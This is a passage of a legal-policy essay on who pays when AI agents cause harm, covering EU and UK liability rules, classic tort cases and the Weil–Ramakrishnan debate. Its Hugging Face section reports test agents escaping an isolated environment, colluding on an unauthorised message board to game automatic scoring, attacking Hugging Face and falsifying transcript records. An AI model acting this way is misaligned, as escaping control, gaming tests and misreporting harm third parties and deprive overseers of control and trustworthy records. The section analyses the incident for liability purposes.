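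Firms that are liable for the same damage can be jointly liable. The tenant can then claim the full €40,000 from either the vendor or the lab and leave them to settle who pays in the end. This removes much of the need to work out which of them made the mistake. If a court finds that the agent was defective, she can win against the vendor without knowing whether the fault was in the vendor's instructions or the lab's model.

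But the vendor then needs to know whether the model was flawed. Article 14 lets a firm that has paid compensation recover money from other liable firms under national law. The disclosure rule and the presumptions that help the tenant probably do not help a vendor seeking money from a lab. The vendor may therefore have to prove the flaw in the model to the ordinary national standard, with whatever evidence its contract with the lab lets it demand.

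The manufacturer may also have given up the right to recover. Under Article 12, it cannot recover from a small software supplier if it waived that right in their contract. The exception protects start-ups, which might otherwise face a claim larger than the company is worth. It does not cover a large AI lab, or a small firm that counts as large once its linked companies are included.

### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

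A letting company that writes a heating agent for its own buildings is a manufacturer, because the definition includes firms that develop a product for their own use. A company that buys an agent and chooses among its settings is not a manufacturer. Most deployers that adapt an agent fall between these two cases.

Whether an adaptation counts as a substantial modification usually depends on whether the vendor foresaw it and how it affects the hazard. Suppose the letting company connects the heating agent to the building's door locks so that it can tell who is at home. This looks like a substantial modification, because the vendor probably never considered that function and the agent might now lock somebody out in the cold. Telling the agent to save as much money as possible probably isn't one, since any vendor of a heating agent would expect it. Switching off the vendor's minimum temperature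 clearly raises the risk, but a vendor that provided the switch must have foreseen that somebody would use it.

The modification must also be outside the manufacturer's control, and a vendor keeps control of changes it authorises or consents to. If the vendor's terms allow customers to connect whatever they like, it may remain responsible for the door locks. A cautious vendor will therefore list the connections it allows and forbid the rest, which gives deployers less freedom but makes it clearer who is responsible.

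The answer is less certain if the company only uses the modified agent in its own buildings. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has already placed on the market. The company would argue that it put nothing into service, because the vendor had already sold the agent. But the recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one, which would make the company its first user. The second reading seems better, because otherwise a firm could rebuild an agent completely and avoid liability by keeping it in-house.

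As a manufacturer, the company would face the same disclosure duty and presumptions as the vendor. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the agent that its modification did not affect, but that would be hard to prove if it had deleted its log after seven days.

### Two British views

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026. The statement is not binding, but leading technology barristers wrote it and judges may well consult it. The Taskforce concludes that existing English law is generally adequate to deal with harm from AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless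 acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

This is of limited help to a tenant in Leeds who cannot tell which party was careless, because the claimant still has to prove negligence. Strict product liability will normally apply only if the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

The Taskforce expects liability to become less likely further up the supply chain. A firm that makes a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should know that the tool makes errors radiologists will struggle to spot. The developer of the general-purpose model the tool is built on probably owes no duty for uses it could not foresee. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, another law firm's summary, calls the firms in between a "squeezed middle" because they may owe customers money that they cannot recover from the model's developer.

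In the Taskforce's hospital example, an NHS trust uses an outside firm's diagnostic tool and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust could be liable for the whole loss even if it took every reasonable step, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. This means the trust, which has lawyers and a contract, has to argue about whose fault it was, and the patient does not. The arrangement is sensible where the deployer is large and has taken on somebody's care, but it would be harder to justify for a landlord with one building.

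A&O Shearman explains that an English court may also draw inferences, or view the claimant's evidence more favourably, if the defendant's failure to keep information helped cause the uncertainty. That would help the tenant against the letting company, but the judge would decide how much.

Users who are harmed may receive less compensation. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's example of a driver who knows that tidal sands are dangerous, follows an AI system's route across them and gets stuck. A court would probably reduce his compensation for the cost of recovering the car.

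Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is much less satisfied with the law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), it complains that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and money and are badly placed to spot risks. It wants responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government made no commitments by its deadline to reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

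The Committee and the Taskforce disagree less than they seem to, because the Taskforce was describing the law, not proposing reforms. The Committee is right that a small landlord cannot negotiate with an AI lab. But a bank or a government department can, and even a small deployer may be the only party that knows what its agent is allowed to access. If the law always put the burden on the developer, deployers would have less reason to restrict their agents' permissions, which is often the cheapest precaution.

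### What contracts can and cannot shift

Contracts mainly decide who ends up paying after the victim has recovered her money. Suppose a defect in the lab's model costs the vendor €40,000, and their contract caps the lab's liability at a year's fees, €12,000. The vendor bears the other €28,000, even if it had no way of finding the flaw. The cap does not bind the tenant, who can still sue the lab for the full amount under the EU directive. An indemnity could then let the lab recover some of that from the vendor.

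Contracts can also change what a firm has to prove. HSF Kramer, summarising the Taskforce's January draft, gives the example of a developer that guarantees a certain level of accuracy. If the system falls short, the developer has broken the contract however careful it was. A letting company could ask its vendor to guarantee that the agent will never let a building fall below 8°C. After a freeze, the company would need to prove only that the agent let the temperature fall below that level, not that anybody was negligent. The contract could also require the vendor to keep full logs for three years and hand them over after an accident.

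A contract between the vendor and the letting company cannot take away the rights of the friend with the cello, who signed nothing. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the clause is reasonable. An indemnity may be worth little if the firm that gave it goes bankrupt. Even with a clause that makes the vendor pay for its own mistakes, the letting company faces the tenant's problem of proving whose mistake it was if nobody recorded what the agent did.

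### Two hunters and one pellet

In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson. A bird flew up between Summers and the other two, and both fired in his direction from about 75 yards. They had the same kind of gun and the same size shot. A pellet hit Summers in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters, Tice and Simonson, carelessly fired towards Summers, and a pellet from one of their guns injured him. Under the ordinary rule, Summers would have lost against both, because each man was only 50 percent likely to have fired the pellet. The California Supreme Court held that since both had been careless, each had to prove that he had not fired it. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. The court reasoned that otherwise each could avoid liability by blaming the other,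 leaving the only innocent person with the loss.

The court added that defendants are usually in a better position to show who caused an injury. That argument was weak in this case, because the hunters knew no more than Summers did. It applies better to firms that run agents, because those firms can keep logs.

Suppose two agents can switch off the boiler in the tenant's building: the vendor's heating agent and the gas supplier's agent, which cuts consumption when prices are high. Neither has a minimum temperature setting. The boiler recorded a shutdown command on the night of the frost but not which agent sent it. If the tenant can show that both firms were careless, *Summers* fits almost perfectly. A firm can then clear itself with a log showing that its agent sent nothing, but probably can't if it has no log.

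The rule does not help her if one of the firms took reasonable care, because the court applied it to two hunters who had both done something wrong. So before she can use the rule, she needs evidence that both firms were careless, not just one.

*Summers* is also little help when agents cause harm together. Suppose the heating agent lowers the temperature to 10°C, which is safe on its own, and the gas supplier's agent then cuts the gas for six hours, which would have been safe in a warmer building. The pipe freezes only because both happened. Both agents clearly caused the harm, but it is hard to decide whether either firm was at fault, since each can say that its agent behaved sensibly on its own. The letting company may be the best defendant here, because it connected both agents to the boiler and may have been the only firm that knew about the other two.

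The rule becomes harsher as the number of careless firms grows. If there are two, each has an even chance of having caused the harm, but if there are twenty, a firm with a 5 percent chance could have to pay for everything. English law has a similar exception from *Fairchild* (2002), in which several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos and scientists could not establish whose exposure had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this exception outside personal injury. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce expects it to be difficult to hold providers liable for the most autonomous systems unless tort law develops.

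### Hugging Face and harm before release

OpenAI was running all of the about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so *Summers* isn't needed to decide who was responsible for them. The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. OpenAI had built the models, set up the test and held the records, so all three tests for placing the burden point to OpenAI. It had no deployer or customer to pass the burden to.

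Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI's records. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days on the company's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. In his summary of the same title (2026), Greenblatt explains that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that the attack grew out of this. The agents most often said they joined to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

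Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own servers, which might show that somebody had broken in but not why. The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because agents had deliberately falsified the recorded result of a command in more than 7 percent of them. The falsifications the investigators found were easy to spot, and they saw no agent succeed in changing the original transcripts. Still, a court should be wary of a log that the agent could write to.

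The investigation is much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI was careless. Under their agreement with the company, the researchers could not assess its safeguards, the extent of the breach or its own inquiry. Nearly all their data came from one week, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards since May. A claimant suing for negligence would need the evidence that the agreement left out and would have to get it through disclosure. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. After the break-in, The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

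California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of making deceptive promises about safety. Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up its profits from the practices. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the suit also relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeks civil penalties.

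California has to prove its case like any other claimant, and nothing in these reports suggests that it is seeking compensation for Hugging Face. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). This matters because AB 316 still lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. That reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were no worse than other labs', but it also makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

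The EU's new product rules would not apply to this case, because the break-in happened too early and Hugging Face is a company. A private individual who lost files in a later attack could sue, but the lab could still avoid liability by proving that it had neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service.

If a test ran entirely in California, the lab could easily prove that it hadn't put the agent into service, because putting a product into service means using it in the EU. A test in Paris would be harder to classify. The victim could argue that the lab develops agents for its own use and that testing them is part of its business, so the test was the first commercial use. The lab would answer that testing a product comes before using it. The lab has the burden of proving the exemption, but its logs can't resolve a dispute about the meaning of "use".

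## When the facts cannot be found, should the firm pay all, part or none of the loss?

Even if every firm has to prove what happened in the part of an agent's work that it controls, a court may still be unable to tell whether anyone was careless, or whether the agent caused the harm at all. The firm could then pay for all of the loss, none of it, or a share that reflects how likely it is to be responsible.

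### Tigers, dynamite and frontier models

If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand, the neighbour has to pay even if he took every reasonable precaution. So does a firm whose blasting hits a passer-by with rubble. American courts call these activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* puts the development of the most advanced AI models in the same category.

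He argues that some harm will not follow from any lapse that a victim could identify. Suppose a vendor runs its heating agent through 1,000 simulated frosts, and the agent would really fail in one frost out of 2,000. The chance that it passes every test is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 61%

If the vendor then installs the agent in 2,000 buildings, the agent will, on average, freeze one of them in the first hard frost. A thousand clean tests look like reasonable care, so the tenant in that building would probably lose a negligence case. Under strict liability, she would win if she showed that the agent caused her loss. The difficulty is greater with a frontier model because nobody is sure which situations to test.

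Under strict liability, the victim also does not have to show that a lapse, such as a skipped safety test, made a difference.

People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a regulator has to take a view on this before it can write rules. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, published a defence of liability on the grounds that it needs no such agreement in advance and draws on what the companies themselves know. A developer whose model is safe will pay little, and one with private doubts has a reason to act on them. This is an advantage over detailed rules, but it depends on developers judging their own models well, because a developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless will expect to pay nothing under any liability rule.

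Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims must still prove what caused the harm. Someone suing a tiger's owner, for example, has to show that the tiger injured them. Strict liability therefore does not resolve a case in which the boiler may have failed by itself.

### The case for leaving the loss where it fell

Suppose a vendor's agent runs the heating in 1,000 buildings. In a typical winter, pipes would burst in six of them anyway, and the agent's mistakes add another four. Ten tenants sue for €40,000 each, and nobody can tell which four the agent harmed. The chance that the agent caused any one tenant's loss is 40 percent, so under the "more likely than not" standard all ten lose, including the four it harmed. But if the vendor had to pay all ten, it would pay for six accidents it didn't cause. Whenever the chance is below half, making the firm pay in full produces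 more wrong results than making it pay nothing.

Easier proof also raises the price of weak claims. Take a $40,000 claim in an American court, where each side normally pays its own lawyers. The claimant has a 10 percent chance of winning, a trial would cost her $6,000, and it would cost the firm $15,000. Her claim is worth $4,000 on average, so she has no reason to go to trial. If a new presumption raises her chance to 30 percent, the claim is worth $12,000 and she can credibly threaten to sue. The firm would then rather settle for anything up to

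$12,000 + $15,000 = $27,000

More than half of that amount reflects the cost of the firm's own defence. This is a good argument against presumptions that apply to all claimants. It is weaker against a presumption limited to claimants whose evidence the firm holds, because their claims may look weak only for that reason.

The third argument is that firms might stop offering useful things. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. In another example, a developer lets a university adapt its model to diagnose rare diseases, but the university does so carelessly and a patient is misdiagnosed. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay in either case, though a completely general rule of strict liability would require it.

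He is more worried about small decisions than about whether firms release models at all. A developer has to decide, for example, how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the model answers a million such questions. Each answer is worth $1 to the person who asked and earns the developer 10 cents, and one of the million leads to $500,000 of harm. The answers are worth $1 million to users, which is more than the harm, but under strict liability the developer would earn $100,000 and pay $500,000, so it would have the model refuse.

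Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would address such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change the decision, and the figures support him. If the government gives the developer $900,000 for its research, the developer still saves $400,000 by refusing to answer. Only a subsidy of more than 40 cents for each answer would change its decision, and no government is likely to set a rate for every kind of answer a model can give.

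Negligence law avoids the problem in principle, because a developer that was right to answer owes nothing. In practice, the developer may still have to pay for lawyers, settlements and the occasional wrong verdict. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks judges should perhaps dismiss many misuse claims early, as they already do in other areas. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check whether their customers have a driving licence.

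He also cites vaccines, because fear of liability probably drove some makers out of the market before Congress protected them. But Congress also created a public fund, financed by a tax on each dose, and since the late 1980s Americans harmed by a vaccine have claimed from it first. If a listed injury appears within a set time, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The example therefore supports protecting firms that produce large public benefits, but not leaving the people they harm without compensation.

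### What Weil and Ramakrishnan still disagree about

The programming tutor is not a fair test of Weil's position, because he only needs to defend strict liability for harm from abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan has several objections to this narrower version too.

American courts have generally applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, which is why gun makers are not liable under it. Under the third Restatement, an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, and many firms may soon be developing models with dangerous abilities, which could put that work outside the doctrine. These obstacles bind only judges, and Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that state legislatures could tell courts to apply strict liability to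 specified kinds of AI harm.

Ramakrishnan's other objection, that abnormally dangerous abilities are hard to separate from the rest, would trouble a legislature as well. Carrying out a long cyberattack on a power grid without human help is presumably an abnormally dangerous ability. Finding weaknesses in complicated code may or may not be, and finding them in simple code probably isn't. He sees no way to draw the line except by considering how much risk each ability creates and how good the reasons are for releasing it, which is already the test in negligence law. He adds that releasing a model with hacking abilities may be the right decision if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

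His last point is his best. Legislatures are used to drawing lines, and with a list of covered abilities, developers would at least know in advance whether they were covered. But a list cannot easily account for what defenders gain.

The two are closer on plain malfunctions than they sound. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully written rule of strict liability for obvious malfunctions would largely escape his criticism, because it would seldom punish a careful developer or suppress anything useful. He thinks his malfunction doctrine can achieve most of the same result within negligence law.

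The remaining case is the developer that can prove it was careful. The vendor with a thousand clean tests would pay under strict liability but could win under either of Ramakrishnan's versions. He accepts that the legal system may refuse some injured people compensation to avoid depriving others of a valuable technology. That is a reason not to discourage the vendor, but it doesn't justify making one tenant bear the cost of a benefit that everybody shares. A public fund would compensate the tenant without making the vendor pay. Ramakrishnan sees a case for such a fund, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but he doubts that it should cover only injuries caused by AI.

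Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much to expect of the courts. In an article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, Ramakrishnan treated tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil, who replied in a 2024 article, wants tort law to play the central role because he thinks liability directly addresses the main policy problem of frontier AI.

### A $200 billion accident

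Liability can influence a firm only through what the firm has to lose. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets, its model could cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose between three safety regimes. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is the cost of the regime it chooses plus the probability of harm times $5 billion, although society as a whole bears the full $200 billion if the harm occurs.

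| Cost of safety regime | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the cheapest regime, although the most expensive one is by far the best for society. Making the developer liable for all losses does not help, because it cannot pay for them all.

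Negligence law can do better here, because it fully protects a developer that takes reasonable care from liability. If the $50 million regime counts as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays only $50 million. It expects to pay $60 million with the cheapest regime, so it adopts the $50 million one. But if courts require the $200 million regime, the developer still does better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy.

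A court that weighed costs against benefits would require the $200 million regime, but the developer would ignore it. Requiring only the $50 million regime instead would cut society's expected cost almost in half. Judges are unlikely to reason this way after a disaster, and they could hardly announce a lower standard for firms that cannot pay.

The protection must also be reliable. Suppose a careful developer still loses some of the time because it cannot convince the court of its care. With the $50 million regime, its expected cost is then

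$50 million + 0.5% × q × $5 billion

where q is the chance that it loses after a disaster. Once q exceeds 40 percent, the total is more than $60 million and the developer goes back to the cheapest regime. A jury that has just heard about $200 billion of damage may not readily believe that the developer was careful, particularly if the developer has the burden of proof. Reversing the burden could therefore weaken the advantage that negligence law has in such cases, unless developers can prove their care with good records.

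The leading labs are worth far more than $5 billion, though a lab that had just caused a disaster on this scale might not be. The two rules differ less when a developer has more to lose. A developer would choose the $200 million regime under strict liability if it stood to lose more than $37.5 billion, and under negligence law if it stood to lose more than $30 billion and courts required that regime.

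In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes two remedies for firms that cannot pay. One is to require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, which would put an insurer's money at stake as well. But Ramakrishnan thinks it is difficult to insure developers of general-purpose models against misuse because the models have so many possible uses.

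Weil's other remedy is punitive damages after a near miss, meaning an accident small enough to pay for that might have become one that wasn't. After the $200 billion disaster, $195 billion of the harm would go unpaid. If there are 100 near misses for every disaster, an extra award after each one of

$195 billion / 100 = $1.95 billion

would make up the difference, and the developer could afford it. If there are only ten, the award would have to be $19.5 billion, which the developer could not pay either. In a post for LawAI, Weil concedes that liability struggles with disasters that are unlikely to give such warnings. There is a further problem of proof, because a court would have to estimate how often near misses turn into disasters before it had seen a single disaster.

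### Paying 40 percent to everybody

Under proportional liability, a firm pays the loss multiplied by the chance that it was responsible. Each of the ten tenants would get €16,000.

| What the vendor pays each tenant | Total paid | Paid for pipes that would have burst anyway | Left unpaid to tenants the agent harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | €0 | €160,000 |
| Everything | €400,000 | €240,000 | €0 |
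| 40 percent | €160,000 | €96,000 | €96,000 |

Only proportional liability makes the vendor pay for exactly as much damage as its agent causes, so the vendor has reason to fix the agent only when the fix costs less than the damage it prevents. Suppose a fix would prevent all four extra accidents and end the claims. At €100,000 the fix is worth making, but a vendor that never pays has no reason to make it. A vendor that has to pay all ten tenants would make the fix even at €300,000, when it is not worth making.

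But no tenant gets the right amount. Six are paid for something the agent did not do, and the other four get less than half of what they lost. Proportional liability makes each error smaller but spreads the errors across more tenants, and they total €192,000, compared with €160,000 under the ordinary rule. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether tort law is meant mainly to give firms the right incentives or to decide correctly between two parties.

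Some American courts already award part of the loss in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a clinic was slow to diagnose a man's lung cancer, and the delay reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39 percent to 25 percent. He would probably have died anyway, so his family would have received nothing under the ordinary standard, but Washington State's highest court let the case go ahead. Courts that value the lost chance in proportion would award 14 percent of the damages for a death, or $140,000 out of $1 million. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a similar English case, the House of Lords refused to compensate a lost chance of recovery.

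One drawback of proportional liability that matters for agents is that it gives every claim some value, however weak. A claimant with a 10 percent chance of being right about a $40,000 loss would be entitled to $4,000, and the two sides might spend $21,000 on a trial to establish that.

Partial payment can also reward a firm for uncertainty it created. Suppose the letting company's log would have proved that the agent turned off the heating, making the company liable for the full €40,000. If the company deletes the log, the court might find only an even chance that the agent was responsible and order it to pay €20,000. A court should therefore deny the discount to a firm that ought to have kept the evidence. The discount makes more sense for a vendor that kept proper records and still cannot say what happened.

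### DES and the sellers of an identical drug

Market-share liability is for victims who know what kind of product hurt them but not who made it. Judith Sindell's mother was pregnant with her when she took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors then prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Years later Sindell developed a malignant bladder tumour, which she blamed on the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out whose product her mother had taken.

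The rule in *Summers v. Tice* was little help to the claimant in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Both hunters in *Summers* were in court, so one of them had certainly fired the pellet, whereas the company that made the DES in *Sindell* might not be among those she had sued. The California Supreme Court adapted the rule by four votes to three. If a claimant sues the makers of a substantial share of the market, each has to prove that it could not have made the dose in question. A maker that cannot prove this pays in proportion to its share of the market.

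If the damages are $1 million and the three defendants had 40, 30 and 20 percent of the market, they pay $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000. The claimant bears the remaining $100,000, because the same court held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that no defendant has to cover another company's share. A maker may pay a daughter for harm caused by a pill it didn't sell, but if all the daughters sue, each maker pays for roughly as much harm as it caused.

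This works because every company made DES to the same formula, so a larger share of sales meant a larger share of the harm. Agents differ much more. Suppose one heating agent has 80 percent of the market and fails in one frost out of 10,000, while its rival has 20 percent and fails in one out of 1,000. If a building freezes and nobody knows which of the two was running, the chance that it was the rival is

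(0.2 × 1/1,000) / (0.2 × 1/1,000 + 0.8 × 1/10,000) ≈ 71%

Market-share liability would charge the rival only 20 percent and make the safer vendor pay for most of the rival's mistakes. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers, partly because guns are not interchangeable. A court could weight each vendor's share by its failure rate, but it would need reliable test results from every vendor.

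The obvious use for such a rule is a cyberattack that used an openly released model, when the victim cannot tell which one. Each developer's share would be hard to calculate, because people can copy these models freely and nobody counts how often they run. The makers of DES also all sold the drug for the use that caused the harm, whereas most developers of open models do not release them for hacking.

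Dividing the loss by market share would not help the tenant either, because she knows which agent ran her heating, and the other possible cause is that the boiler broke down.

### England's proposal to share the risk

In a consultation that opened on 8 October 2026, the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes a risk-sharing mechanism and a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases in England and Wales with "exceptional evidential difficulties". It would also extend strict product liability to software and AI systems, including those that people download or use online, and allow compensation for lost or corrupted data.

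The present law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, was supposed to give injured people a simple route to compensation when the producer knew far more about the product than they did. Few cases have led to published judgments, but the Law Commission thinks those judgments suggest that claimants have serious trouble proving a defect and a causal link, especially in complex technical disputes. In December 2025 it said its review would consider whether the burden of proof was "too onerous". Freshfields' *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* pointed out similarities to the EU's reform and raised the question of whether presumptions would follow.

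The British proposal is similar to the EU directive but not identical. Article 10 of the directive lets a court presume a defect, a causal link or both, and the defendant then pays everything or nothing. The Law Commission's list of main proposals mentions a presumption only for the defect. That alone would not settle whether the agent or the boiler caused the Leeds tenant's loss. Risk-sharing might help her if it applied to causation. A court that thought the two causes equally likely could then award her half her loss. A European court might award her all of it, and the ordinary English rule would give her none.

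The threshold may matter as much as the shares. The directive refers to "excessive" difficulties, which a judge can assess from the claimant's own case, but if the word were "exceptional", the judge might compare her difficulties with those in other cases. If agents become common and their logs are often missing, a vendor could then argue that the tenant's difficulty is ordinary. A narrow threshold would keep out the small, weak claims that make proportional liability expensive, but it should depend on how hard it is for the claimant to prove her case, not on how many others have the same problem.

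England has tried sharing the loss before, in the asbestos cancer cases that followed *Fairchild*. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Many of the employers no longer existed or had no insurance, so their shares would have gone unpaid. Within three months Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma, the cancer in question, and made each responsible employer liable for the whole loss. Shares could also go unpaid among the companies behind an AI agent if the court assigns the largest share to a small vendor that goes bankrupt.

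The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. The government already plans to build on them. In its budget of 28 October 2026, it promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Ministers have not said whether they are considering compensation for victims, legal duties for software vendors, or both.

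The choice matters because businesses suffer much of the damage. A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. But the 1987 Act covers only personal injury and some damage to private property. Unless the government widens that cover, a company will still need a contract to rely on or proof that someone was careless when somebody else's agent wrecks its systems.
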